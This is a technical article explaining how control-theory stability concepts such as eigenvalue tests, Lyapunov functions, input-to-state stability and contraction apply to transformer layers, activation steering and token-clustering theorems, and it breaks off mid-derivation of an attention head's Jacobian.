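# Stability guarantees from control theory for transformer networks

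## Transformers as dynamical systems and the linear stability test

Control theory studies systems whose state changes over time and the inputs that steer them. Classic examples are aircraft, motors and chemical reactors. When a system's equations are linear, an engineer can prove with a short computation that the state will stay bounded, settle at a target value or recover from a disturbance. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current large language models. It represents each token of a text (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token.

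Control theory has been applied to transformers through activation steering, which changes a trained model's behaviour by altering its internal vectors during inference, without changing its weights. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) treats these alterations as the output of a controller and claims a classical stability property for them. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) derives bounds on how far a steered model can miss its target. To judge such claims, a reader needs to know the network's equations, the stability test for linear systems, and the assumptions behind that test.

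### The update inside one block

A transformer layer, or block, makes two additions to the vectors that enter it. Let x(k) be the table of vectors entering block k, with one row per token. In the common design, which *Selective Steering* (2026) sets out for text-generating models, the update is

a(k) = x(k) + Attnₖ(Norm(x(k)))

x(k+1) = a(k) + MLPₖ(Norm(a(k)))

The running sum x is the residual stream. Each sub-layer adds its output to the stream. The design is called "pre-normalisation" because Norm acts before each sub-layer.

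Norm brings each token's vector to a standard size. One version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, and another, RMSNorm, only divides by their root mean square. Both then multiply each entry by a learned factor.

Attention (Attn) moves information between tokens. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) writes the output of one attention head as P X Wⱽ, where X holds the input vectors, Wⱽ is a fixed matrix of weights, and P is a table of non-negative numbers whose rows each sum to one. Each token therefore receives a weighted average of transformed token vectors. The head computes P from X by taking dot products between transformed vectors and turning them into proportions with softmax. In a model that generates text from left to right, a token draws only on itself and earlier tokens.

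The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The simplest such function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. After the last block, a final matrix turns the last token's vector into a score for each possible next token.

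### Layers as time steps

A discrete-time system is a rule that takes the state at step k, and possibly an input, to the state at step k+1. The block equations already have this form if k counts layers. Skifstad and colleagues write φₖ for the whole of block k and u(k) for the vector that an operator adds after it:

x(k+1) = φₖ(x(k)) + u(k)

The activations are the state and the added vector is the control input. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (Nettasinghe and Joseph, 2026) adds the vector before the block instead, so the block transforms it along with the activations. The two conventions give different input matrices in the linear model below.

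The idea of treating a deep network as a differential equation solved in small steps is older than its use in steering. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) traces it to work from 2017 and 2018. In *Flowing Through Layers*, Fein-Ashley (2025) applies it to transformers using the update x + (1/N) f(x) for a network of N layers, and proves that the result approaches a smooth flow as N grows. The proof requires the same f in every layer and a finite limit on how fast f changes with its input. A trained transformer has different weights in every layer and no factor 1/N, and Kim and colleagues proved that standard attention has no such limit when its inputs are unbounded. The discrete form, with a separate φₖ for each layer, is therefore the safer starting point.

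Besides the steps from layer to layer, a language model takes one step per token as it generates text, and each of those steps runs through the entire stack of layers. Skifstad and colleagues plan their interventions over the layers of a single pass and reapply the plan for every new token.

The full state is the table of all token vectors, but control papers usually follow only the last token. Nettasinghe and Joseph hold the other rows fixed and vary only the last one. This is exact within a single pass, because earlier tokens do not attend to the last token and a change to it cannot affect them. It is not exact when someone steers every token position, because the other rows then change too. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) goes further and treats the attention output as an outside input to the token's trajectory. This is looser, because the token's own vector helps set the attention weights,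 so part of that input is feedback from the state.

### Computing and adding a steering vector

Most steering vectors come from a subtraction of averages. One collects N pairs of texts, the first of each pair showing some behaviour (refusing a request, say) and the second not. The model processes both, and one records the residual stream at a chosen layer, often at the last token. With aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ for the two recordings from pair i, the difference-in-means vector as *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives it is

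v = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

and steering replaces the activation h at that layer by h + αv, where the number α sets the strength.

Suppose activations have two entries, and the recordings for two pairs are (3, 5) against (1, 1) and (5, 4) against (1, 0). The differences are (2, 4) and (4, 4), and their mean is v = (3, 4), which has length 5. Steering h = (2, 1) with α = 0.5 produces (3.5, 3). Skifstad and colleagues measure how much of a feature an activation carries by its dot product with the unit vector along v, here (0.6, 0.8). Steering raises this feature strength from 2 to 4.5.

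Methods differ in how many pairs they use and where they add the resulting vector. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), Activation Addition uses one pair and adds the vector at one token position, while Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every position during generation. Contrastive Activation Addition usually uses dozens to hundreds of pairs, according to *From Weights to Activations* (2026). Averaging also hides disagreement among the individual differences. For example, (9, 0) and (−3, 8) point in very different directions, but their mean is (3, 4). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore examines whether the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and their mean predicts whether a vector will work reliably.

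In control terms, a fixed αv is an open-loop input because the operator adds the same vector whatever the state is. A closed-loop method measures the state first. Skifstad and colleagues compute the feature strength at each layer during the forward pass and scale the correction by its distance from a target value, the setpoint. Nguyen and colleagues treat the difference of means as an error signal and its multiplier as a controller's gain. Under this interpretation, they claim input-to-state stability (roughly, bounded disturbances produce bounded deviations) for a suitable range of gains. However, their error signal is an average over two sets of prompts, so it can be small even when the errors on individual prompts are large.

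### Jacobian, operator norm and Lipschitz constant

Whether an added vector fades or grows on its way through the layers depends on how sensitive each layer is to its input. The Jacobian records that sensitivity at one point. It is the matrix of partial derivatives, with one row per output entry and one column per input entry. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂², x₂/2)

Its Jacobian has the rows (1, 2x₂) and (0, 1/2). At (0, 0), a nudge of 0.01 in x₂ moves the output by about (0, 0.005). At (0, 3), where the first row is (1, 6), the same nudge moves it by about (0.06, 0.005). A Jacobian therefore describes a nonlinear function only near the point where it is evaluated.

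The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. For Euclidean length, this equals the matrix's largest singular value. The Jacobian above has operator norm 1 at (0, 0) and about 6.1 at (0, 3).

The Lipschitz constant extends the idea from a point to a region. It is the smallest K for which ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖ holds for all x, y in the region. Kim and colleagues compute it with a standard theorem: if a differentiable function has a finite constant on the whole space, K is the supremum of the Jacobian's operator norm. The same is true on any convex region. The example has a local Lipschitz constant of about 6.1 on the strip where x₂ lies between −3 and 3, but it has no constant on the whole plane because the Jacobian entry 2x₂ is unbounded. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) uses local constants because dot-product attention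 also has no global one.

For a linear map x ↦ Ax, the Jacobian is A at every point and the Lipschitz constant is the operator norm of A.

### The stability test for linear systems

The standard linear model in discrete time is

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

where the matrix A carries the state forward and B determines how the input enters. With no input, the state after k steps is Aᵏx(0). If x(0) lies along an eigenvector of A, a direction that A only scales, each step multiplies it by the eigenvalue λ, and after k steps the factor is λᵏ. Hence the test as Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, state it: the system is asymptotically stable exactly when every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1. Since eigenvalues can be complex numbers, engineers say that they must lie inside the unit circle. "Asymptotically stable" means that a state which starts near zero stays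 near zero and tends to zero as k goes to infinity. An eigenvalue outside the circle makes the system unstable. For eigenvalues on the circle itself, Chen (2021) gives the finer rule in his lecture notes: the state stays bounded without dying out, unless a repeated eigenvalue there lacks a full set of eigenvectors, in which case it grows.

An equivalent test avoids eigenvalues and works with a quantity like energy. Take V(x) = xᵀPx for a symmetric matrix P, and call P positive definite if V(x) is positive for every nonzero x. Over one step without input, V changes by xᵀ(AᵀPA − P)x. So one picks a positive definite Q, often the identity, and solves

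AᵀPA − P = −Q

for P. If the solution is positive definite, V is a positive quantity that falls by xᵀQx at every step, and the state has to shrink to zero. Dahleh and colleagues state the converse too: when all eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle, a positive definite P exists for every such Q, and it is unique. V then bears the name of a Lyapunov function.

The scalar system x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) + u(k) illustrates both tests. Starting from 10 with zero input, the state runs 10, 8, 6.4, 5.12 and reaches about 1.07 after ten steps. The eigenvalue is 0.8. With Q = 1, the Lyapunov equation is 0.64p − p = −1, so p ≈ 2.78, which is positive. V drops from about 278 to 178 in the first step, a fall of exactly x(0)² = 100. A constant input of 1 drives the state toward 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, and a constant input of 2 drives it toward 10.

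With 1.1 in place of 0.8, the state grows from 10 to about 26 in ten steps, and the Lyapunov equation gives p ≈ −4.76, so the system fails the test. Feedback can stabilize the system. If the operator sets u(k) = −0.4x(k), the system becomes x(k+1) = 0.7x(k), which passes. Choosing the gain, here 0.4, is the core of linear control design.

The procedure is the same in two dimensions. NPTEL's *Controllability, Observability and Stability of Discrete Time Systems* uses the matrix A with rows (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) and sets Q to the identity. The solution, P = −I, is negative definite. The eigenvalues of A are −1 ± i, with magnitude √2, so each step rotates the state and lengthens it by about 41%.

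### What the test assumes

The eigenvalue argument assumes that the same matrix A is applied at each step. When the matrix changes, the eigenvalues of the separate matrices don't determine whether the system is stable. Let M send (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, 0) and let N send it to (0, 2x₁). Both matrices have only the eigenvalue 0, and applying either one twice gives zero. But if they alternate, starting with N applied to (1, 0), the state becomes (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8), doubling at every step. Changing the matrix can also stabilise a system. An exercise by Dahleh and colleagues gives a system that no constant feedback gain can stabilise, but that reaches zero within four steps if the gain alternates between −1 and 3. Stability depends on the product of the matrices in the order they are applied. In a transformer, Nettasinghe and Joseph obtain a different Jacobian for each layer and for each prompt.

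The test defines stability as a property of an equilibrium, a state that the system maps to itself at every step. For a transformer, this would be a vector at which the attention and MLP outputs of every block sum to zero. Training does not require such a vector to exist, and *Intrinsic Structure* reports that residual-stream norms grow with depth. An equilibrium is especially important for nonlinear systems, because Dahleh and colleagues' proof that a nonlinear system inherits stability from its linear approximation covers only a neighbourhood of an equilibrium.

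The linear stability test describes behavior as k goes to infinity, but a twelve-layer model takes only twelve steps. After twelve steps, a factor of 0.8 leaves 7% of a disturbance, and the "unstable" factor 1.1 only triples it. Even a system that passes the test can amplify a disturbance at first. The matrix with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues at 0.5, yet its operator norm is about 4.06, and it sends (0, 1) to (4, 0.5), then to (4, 0.25), then to (3, 0.125). In a shallow network, the output layer might well receive the vector while it is still amplified.

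Linear systems obey *superposition*, which means that doubling the input doubles the response, and the response to two inputs together is the sum of the separate responses. This is why we can learn something about the response to every input u by testing only A. Steering research relies on a similar idea when it summarises a steering vector by a slope. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) fits a straight line to the model's preference for the desired answer as the multiplier increases. A line can also be fitted to a curve, however, and *From Weights to Activations* notes that the range of usable multipliers is often narrow.

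Each part of the block violates at least one of these conditions. Attention has no fixed matrix, because it computes the weights P from the state they multiply, and its sensitivity can grow without limit as its inputs spread out. The MLP violates superposition. ReLU maps 1 to 1 and −1 to 0, so superposition would require it to map their sum, 0, to 1, but it maps 0 to 0. Normalisation breaks the proportionality between input and response, since doubling a vector leaves its normalised version almost unchanged. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) points out that normalisation places all inputs to attention on one ellipsoid, whatever their original size.

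## What "stable" can mean for a network with finitely many layers

Asymptotic stability requires an equilibrium and infinitely many steps, and a transformer generally has neither. Control theory defines other kinds of stability, and several of them still make sense for a short sequence of different layers. They give different guarantees about a vector that an operator adds at a middle layer.

### Five definitions

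Let x(k+1) = φₖ(x(k)) + u(k) as before, where u(k) may be a steering vector or an unwanted disturbance. An equilibrium x* is *asymptotically stable* if, with u = 0, nearby states stay near it and converge to it. "Stay near" means that for every distance ε there is a distance δ such that a state starting within δ of x* remains within ε of it at all later steps. Without this condition, an equilibrium would count as stable even if nearby states moved far away before converging to it.

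*Input-to-state stability* (ISS) covers disturbances that keep arriving. Its definition uses two comparison functions. A function γ(s) belongs to class K if it is continuous, strictly increasing and zero at s = 0. A function β(r, k) belongs to class KL if it is a class K function of r for each fixed k and falls to zero as k grows for each fixed r. With the equilibrium at zero, a system is ISS if some such pair satisfies

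‖x(k)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, k) + γ(maxⱼ ‖u(j)‖)

for every start, every input and every k. The term β limits what is left of the starting value, and γ limits the effect of the largest disturbance. The scalar system x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) + u(k) satisfies the inequality with β(r, k) = 0.8ᵏr and γ(s) = 5s, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5.

Asymptotic stability implies input-to-state stability (ISS) for linear systems, but not always for nonlinear ones. Suppose each step moves the state x one unit closer to zero, or all the way if less than a unit remains. Starting from 10, x reaches zero in ten steps. But if a constant input of 2 is added at each step, x grows by one unit per step without limit.

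*Contraction* compares two trajectories of the same system with each other. In discrete time it requires a number ρ < 1 such that

‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(y)‖ ≤ ρ‖x − y‖

for all x, y and k. For a differential equation dx/dt = f(x), Bullo, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues (2021), in *From Contraction Theory to Fixed Point Algorithms on Riemannian and Non-Euclidean Spaces*, set out several equivalent forms. One is that the distance between any two solutions falls at least as fast as e⁻ᶜᵗ, where c > 0 is the contraction rate. Another is a condition on the Jacobian J(x), namely that PJ(x) + J(x)ᵀP + 2cP has no positive eigenvalue at any x. Here P is one fixed positive definite matrix, and √(vᵀPv) serves as the length of a vector v.

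If f does not change with time, a contracting system has exactly one equilibrium, and every trajectory converges to it. A stack of different layers can contract without having an equilibrium. In x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + b(k), the distance between any two trajectories halves at each step, but both keep moving as b(k) changes.

A proof of contraction in continuous time does not automatically apply to residual layers. Bullo and colleagues show that the step x + αf(x) contracts when α lies between 0 and 2c/ℓ², where c is the contraction rate of the differential equation x′ = f(x) and ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of f. A residual block adds its whole update, so α = 1. For f(x) = −3x, both c and ℓ equal 3, so the theorem guarantees contraction only for α below 2/3. The differential equation contracts quickly, but the full step turns x into x − 3x = −2x, which doubles every distance.

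The *finite-horizon gain* from layer m to layer N, over a set S of states at layer m, is the largest value of ‖x(N) − y(N)‖ / ‖x(m) − y(m)‖ over all pairs x(m), y(m) in S. This is the Lipschitz constant on S of the map from layer m to layer N. It can exceed 1, so differences between states don't have to shrink. One can also define the gain for inputs, as the largest output change per unit of added disturbance.

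Finally, a set C is *invariant* if x(k) in C implies x(k+1) in C. When the layers differ, each layer can have its own set, which it must map into the next layer's set. Barrier methods aim for this property, which allows the state to move anywhere inside the set.

### Depth and generated tokens

Time in a language model can be measured by counting either the layers within a single pass or the tokens the model has generated.

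When layers are treated as time steps, the horizon is short and the map changes at every step. Finite-horizon gain and layer-by-layer invariance apply without adjustment, as does contraction, at least as a checkable inequality. Asymptotic stability does not apply, because it concerns the limit of infinitely many steps. ISS also loses most of its content. If the layer index k stops at N, requiring β to fall to zero has no effect, since one can choose a β that stays large through layer N and decays only afterwards. An ISS statement about a 32-layer pass is therefore informative only if its functions are explicit and already small by layer 32.

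Some transformers do repeat one map over depth. In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) studies a model that applies the same core of layers a variable number of times. The median token converges by the sixth loop, while about 10% of tokens are still changing at the eighth, the average depth in training. Stopping each token once its output had settled matched the quality of running eight loops, but used an average of only 4.94. An equilibrium in depth is meaningful for such a model, and each token can have its own. The reduction in loops was measured at one model size with one random seed, and most language models do not repeat their layers this way.

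If each generated token counts as one time step, the same weights act at every step and no final step is built in, so questions about the long run make more sense than they do when each layer is a step. However, the state is all the text so far, which grows with each token. Choosing a token is also discontinuous. If two candidate words have scores of 2.00 and 1.99, a change of 0.02 can switch which one is chosen, and the two resulting texts may have little in common. One way around these problems is to treat stability as the invariance of a single measured quantity, such as the strength of a feature at each new token, and ask whether it stays below a limit.

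Contraction from one generated token to the next would be a defect in most uses. In a contracting system, the influence of the starting point fades, and here the starting point is the prompt. If that influence faded from the model's whole state, the model would lose the information about what the user had asked. A developer may well want a hostile prompt's influence on one safety-related feature to fade over a long answer, however.

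### Trying the definitions on simple cases

If every layer maps all inputs to the same fixed vector, the network is perfectly stable by every definition above, but it gives the same answer to every prompt. Its contraction factor is 0, it reaches its equilibrium in one step, and the next layer removes any disturbance.

A residual block whose attention and MLP both output zero returns its input, so its Jacobian is the identity and all its eigenvalues are 1. The block is neither asymptotically stable nor contracting. It is not input-to-state stable (ISS) either, because a constant push would add up without limit over infinitely many layers. These failures do no harm in a stack of 32 such blocks, where a disturbance to the input keeps its original size and a constant push of 0.1 at every block adds up to 3.2.

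A smaller gain is not always better. "The mixture is safe to drink" and "The mixture is not safe to drink" differ by one short word, but a useful model must answer them differently. Suppose the vectors for the last token of each sentence are 0.5 apart at some early layer, and the right answers need final vectors 10 apart. The gain from that layer to the end must then be at least 20. A proof that the gain is below 5 would show that the model cannot separate the two sentences enough to answer both correctly. A developer wants a low gain for some differences and a high gain for others, which a single worst-case constant cannot express.

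If every layer of a network is Lipschitz near each point of its whole input space, the network has a finite gain, or Lipschitz constant, on every bounded set of inputs. Only the size of that gain is therefore informative. If each of 32 layers can stretch differences between inputs by a factor of at most 1.05, the whole stack stretches them by at most 4.8. With 1.5 per layer, the bound is about 430,000, which would permit almost any behaviour.

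### Eigenvalues of single layers

Two alternating matrices have already shown that the eigenvalue test can fail when the layers differ. A matrix and its own transpose can defeat it too. Take again the matrix A with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5), and follow it with its transpose Aᵀ, which has rows (0.5, 0) and (4, 0.5). Both have the eigenvalue 0.5 twice, so their spectral radius (the largest magnitude among the eigenvalues) is 0.5. The two steps together give

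AᵀA, with rows (0.25, 2) and (2, 16.25),

whose eigenvalues are about 16.5 and 0.004. Three such pairs, six layers in all, can enlarge a disturbance about 4,500 times. Six applications of A alone leave no entry larger than 0.75.

A stretches vectors in one direction about fourfold and turns them towards the first coordinate axis. Applying A again would shrink them, but Aᵀ stretches vectors along almost exactly the direction of A's output, so the two factors of 4.06 multiply.

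When layers differ, one can test for stability by looking for a single measure of length under which every layer shrinks vectors. If the same P and the same ρ < 1 leave AₖᵀPAₖ − ρ²P with no positive eigenvalue for any layer, then each layer reduces √(xᵀPx) to at most ρ times its previous value, regardless of the order of the layers. For A, a P with 1 and 100 on the diagonal works, and each application shrinks the length to at most 0.74 times its previous value. Under the same measure, Aᵀ can make a vector 40 times as long. Aᵀ has a different suitable P, with the large weight on the other coordinate. No single P works for both, because the product of A and Aᵀ would then also have to shrink every vector, which it does not.

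### Attention as motion on a sphere

Researchers have proved asymptotic theorems for simplified transformers in which depth is continuous and has no end. The most detailed ones come from control theorists: Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and Tabuada (2024), in *The asymptotic behavior of attention in transformers*, a manuscript first circulated that December and extended since. They treat each token as a point on a sphere. Attention pulls the point towards a weighted average of transformed tokens, and normalisation puts it back on the surface. If each layer moves the tokens only a little, the motion is close to

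dyᵢ/dt = (I − yᵢyᵢᵀ) Σⱼ αᵢⱼ U yⱼ

where yᵢ is token i as a unit vector, αᵢⱼ is the attention weight that token i gives to token j, and U is the value matrix. The factor I − yᵢyᵢᵀ removes the part of the pull that points straight out of the sphere. The weights αᵢⱼ depend on a matrix QᵀK, which combines the query and key weights of the attention head. With several heads, the pulls add.

All their theorems omit the MLP and let t go to infinity. In the table, "full" attention means that every token attends to every other, and "causal" means the left-to-right attention used in text generation.

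| Attention | Assumptions on the weights | Starting positions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, one head | U is the identity; QᵀK is constant, symmetric and positive definite | Any | Each trajectory settles at some equilibrium |
| Full, any number of heads | U is the identity; QᵀK may vary with depth but is bounded and uniformly continuous | All tokens in one open hemisphere | All tokens converge to one point |
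| Causal, any number of heads | U is the identity; QᵀK may vary but is bounded | No token exactly opposite the first | All tokens converge to the first token |
| Causal, one head | U is constant and symmetric, and its largest eigenvalue is positive and simple; QᵀK is bounded | All tokens in the hemisphere around the top eigenvector of U | All tokens converge to that eigenvector |
| Causal, one head | U varies with depth but stays symmetric and bounded, with a gap below its largest eigenvalue, which is positive; QᵀK is bounded | As in the row above, at the start | All tokens end in a ball around the moving eigenvector |

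Control theorists call the state in which all tokens coincide *consensus*, a term from the study of robots or vehicles that must agree on a common heading. The proof of consensus for full attention with several heads uses a hemisphere as an invariant set. If all tokens lie in one hemisphere, every weighted average of them also points into it, so no token can leave. Within the hemisphere, the outermost token's distance from the centre never increases and stops falling only when all tokens coincide.

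Rodríguez Abella and colleagues use a formula from geometric probability to show that uniformly random tokens almost surely start in one hemisphere if the dimension is at least the number of tokens. By the same formula, the probability drops to one half when there are twice as many tokens as dimensions, and it approaches zero as the text gets longer. The theorem for causal attention with U equal to the identity does not require the tokens to start in one hemisphere.

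Its proof is a good illustration of what ISS can do. The first token attends only to itself, so its pull points straight outwards, normalisation removes it, and the token stays put. For the second token, let a be the cosine of its angle to the first. Then

da/dt = α(1 − a²)

where α is the weight that the second token gives to the first. The right side is positive unless a is 1 or −1, so a rises to 1 from any start except the exact opposite point.

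The third token would behave in the same way if the second already sat on top of the first. Until that happens, the distance e₂ between those two acts as a disturbance on the third token. For the function V(a) = 2/3 − a + a³/3, which is zero at a = 1 and positive for the other angles, the proof derives an inequality of the form

dV/dt ≤ −C₁(1 − a²)² + C₂|e₂|

This makes the third token's angle ISS with e₂ as its input. Since e₂ decays to zero, the third token's deviation does too. The fourth token then has the errors of the second and third as its input, and the same argument applies to each later token.

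These stable states correspond closely to the constant map. When U is the identity, the end state of a 200-token prompt is the first token repeated 200 times, and any other prompt with the same first token ends there too. When U is a constant symmetric matrix, the tokens go to an eigenvector of the weights, so the prompt determines at most which of its two opposite directions they take. Maranzatto, Akkoc and Ulukus (2026) point out in *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics* that if all tokens converge to one fixed point, a language model always produces the same distribution over next tokens. Consensus is usually the goal in robotics, but here it means that information is lost.

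### How much of this happens in a finite stack

The theorems concern unlimited t, but adding layers does not always increase t. With Fein-Ashley's factor of 1/N, the N layers together always cover one unit of t, so adding layers divides that unit into smaller steps without extending it. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding limit for known, bounded weights that vary suitably with depth, and for inputs from a closed, bounded set.

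Two 48-layer stacks can approximate the same asymptotically stable system but bring the tokens together by different amounts. If the second token starts at a right angle to the first and its attention weight α stays at 0.5, the equation above has the solution a = tanh(0.5t). With a step of 1/48 per layer, t reaches 1, a reaches about 0.46, and the tokens are still about 62 degrees apart. With a step of 1/10 per layer, t reaches 4.8 and the angle shrinks to about 10 degrees.

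The proofs also guarantee only very slow clustering. The constant C₁ depends on the smallest attention weight that the assumptions allow. On the unit sphere, Rodríguez Abella and colleagues derive a lower bound of 1/(√d · n · e²ᵇ) for this weight, where d is the width, n is the number of tokens and b is the bound on the size of QᵀK. For d = 1,600, n = 200 and b = 10, this is less than one trillionth. Actual attention weights are mostly far larger than this bound, so real clustering may be much faster, but the theorem does not establish how much clustering has occurred by layer 48.

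Stability is harder to guarantee when the weights change with depth. In the last row of the table, the top eigenvector of U moves at a speed of at most ε, which acts as the disturbance in an ISS-type bound. Let b now be the cosine between a token and the eigenvector, δ the gap below the largest eigenvalue, and c₁ the smallest attention weight. The proof shows that 1 − b changes at a rate of at most −δc₁b(1 − b²) + ε, plus a term for the errors of earlier tokens. Since b(1 − b²) never exceeds about 0.385, if the eigenvector turns faster than 0.385δc₁, this inequality does not force the token closer to it from any position. For tokens near the edge of the hemisphere, where b is almost zero, the guarantee fails even at lower speeds. Each layer of a trained model has its own learned value matrix, and the top eigenvectors of these matrices need not be close together.

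Another difference is that the sphere model normalises the running sum after each addition, whereas pre-normalisation blocks let the residual stream grow. An update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one, so this growth should slow the clustering of directions.

Rodríguez Abella and colleagues ran experiments on GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-Neo 2.7B (32 layers) to see whether consensus appears outside the assumptions. They used 100 prompts of 200 random tokens each and simulated greater depth by repeatedly feeding the final normalised output back in as input. The average cosine similarity to the first token went to one in both models, with and without the MLPs, and also when they replaced the trained weights with random ones. The MLPs sped up convergence in GPT-2 XL and slowed it in GPT-Neo.

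These results make it plausible that the architecture tends to cluster tokens over repeated passes, whatever the weights. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use because, unlike Logan's looped transformer, neither model was trained to take its own final output as input, and the prompts were strings of unrelated words. A model's tokens can collapse together after many passes and still stay well apart during the single pass used in practice.

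### What the MLP can change

Maranzatto and colleagues add an MLP to the sphere model and ask how strong it must be to override attention. The MLP gives each point of the sphere a velocity that depends on that point and the depth but not on the other tokens. They prove that for any attention weights and any target point, there is an MLP with a single hidden neuron that brings tokens from almost every start arbitrarily close to the target. Outside a small region around the target, and except at the exact opposite point, this MLP pushes tokens towards the target at a speed greater than ‖V‖, the operator norm of the value matrix V. Attention forms an average of vectors Vyⱼ, none longer than ‖V‖, so it cannot cancel this push.

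Conversely, they show that for some attention weights, no MLP whose velocity stays below ‖V‖ can hold all the tokens at the target. For example, if V rotates every vector by 90 degrees and all the tokens are at the target, attention pushes each one sideways at speed 1, and an MLP with velocity below 1 cannot counteract this. In simulations with 100 tokens in ten dimensions, the tokens gathered at the target when the MLP's velocity was above the threshold and failed to cluster when it was below. So attention alone does not cluster tokens under all weights, and the theorems above are meaningfully restricted by their assumption of symmetric value matrices.

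The positive half of the result concerns an MLP designed for the proof, including its special activation function. Trained MLPs rarely fall entirely on one side of the threshold. When Maranzatto and colleagues examined deployed models, they found layers in which parts of the MLP's velocity field exceeded the threshold and later layers that stayed below it. Their theorem does not determine what happens when a model has both kinds of layers.

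A second line of work, called *mean-field*, lets the number of tokens go to infinity and follows their distribution. *Reachability and asymptotics of Gaussian Transformer dynamics* (Alcalde, Ji and Zuazua, 2026) assumes that the tokens follow a Gaussian distribution, that the MLP is affine (it multiplies by a matrix A and adds a constant vector, with no nonlinear function), and that there is no normalisation. The distribution then stays Gaussian, so the state consists only of its mean μ and covariance Σ. The covariance describes how spread out the tokens are, and Σ = 0 means that they are all equal.

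With one-dimensional tokens, the equations for the variance σ and the mean become

dσ/dt = 2aσ + 2pσ²

dμ/dt = (a + v + pσ)μ + c

Here a and c come from the MLP, v is the value coefficient, and p is v times the query-key coefficient. The outcome depends on the signs:

- For p = −1 and a = 1, the variance settles at 1. The MLP spreads the tokens out, attention draws them together, and the two balance.
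- For p = −1 and a = −1, the variance tends to zero and the tokens collapse.
- For p = 1 and a = 1, the variance becomes infinite at a finite depth. Starting from σ = 1, this happens at t ≈ 0.35.

The general theorems follow the same pattern for weights that do not change with depth. If V is negative definite and the query-key matrix B is positive definite, the covariance stays bounded. If all eigenvalues of A also have positive real parts, an equilibrium with positive spread in every direction exists, and Alcalde and colleagues prove that it is locally stable under one further condition on V and Σ. If instead no eigenvalue of A has a positive real part and A + Aᵀ has no positive eigenvalue, the covariance tends to zero. When V and B are both positive definite and A + Aᵀ has no negative eigenvalue, the covariance blows up at finite depth. This blow-up cannot happen for tokens on a sphere,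 because normalisation fixes their length.

A stable state therefore need not be collapsed, but the covariance can be stable while the mean is not. In the one-dimensional case, p = −1 can come from v = −1 with a query-key coefficient of 1, or from v = 1 with a coefficient of −1. The variance follows the same path in both cases and, for a = 1, settles at 1. Without a constant term c, the mean then decays to zero if v = −1 and grows exponentially if v = 1.

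Alcalde and colleagues also prove that the rank of Σ cannot change at any finite depth, even when the weights vary from layer to layer. The tokens therefore keep differing in the same number of independent directions, however small the differences become, and collapse exactly only in the limit of infinite depth. Long before that, the differences may be too small for later layers or the computer's arithmetic to use.

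Assuming an affine MLP is a severe restriction. For ReLU, their error bound covers only a short initial stretch of depth and requires the starting covariance to be small compared with 1/‖B‖. They also fed Gaussian inputs into two trained models, the language encoder ModernBERT and the small image model Tiny-DeiT. The distribution stayed close to Gaussian through the early and middle layers but not in the late ones. They then removed the normalisation from Tiny-DeiT and set its attention matrices by hand, but kept the nonlinear MLPs. The covariance stayed bounded when V and B had opposite signs and grew rapidly when they had the same sign. The signs therefore predicted the behaviour of a finite network, but this test did not use trained attention.

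*Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) analyses a network of finite depth T whose weights minimise a training loss plus a penalty on their size. Under its assumptions, in any sufficiently deep network, the energy distance between the optimal flow of tokens at depth t and one clustered state is at most C(e⁻ᵃᵗ + e⁻ᵃ⁽ᵀ⁻ᵗ⁾). This bound is tiny in the middle of the network and loose in two stretches, just after the input and just before the output, whose width does not grow with T. The tokens may therefore be nearly alike through most of the depth and separate again just before the model computes its next-token scores.

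## Attention and sensitivity that grows with the input

An attention head computes its weights from the same vectors that it averages. A small change in one token can therefore shift the average from one token to another, and the output then moves by a distance that depends on how far apart those tokens are. The output can be this sensitive even though an average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them.

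### The Jacobian of one head

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the token vectors that enter the head. To compute the output for token i, the head gives each token j a score

sᵢⱼ = xⱼᵀ G xᵢ

where the matrix G combines the head's query and key weights and includes the usual division by the square root of the head's width. Softmax turns the scores into the weights Pᵢⱼ, and the head forms the average

fᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ

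Attention then multiplies fᵢ by the value matrix Wⱽ. This last step only multiplies the Jacobian by a fixed matrix, so the derivation can leave it out.

Now move every token xⱼ by a small vector εⱼ. By the product rule,

dfᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ εⱼ + Σⱼ (dPᵢⱼ) xⱼ

The first sum mixes the changes with the weights held fixed. The second comes from the change in the weights. Softmax has the derivative dPᵢⱼ = Pᵢⱼ(dsᵢⱼ − Σₖ Pᵢₖ dsᵢₖ), so a token gains weight when its score rises faster than the weighted average of the scores. Each score is a product of two token vectors and changes when either of them moves: dsᵢⱼ = xⱼᵀGεᵢ + εⱼᵀGxᵢ. Putting these together gives

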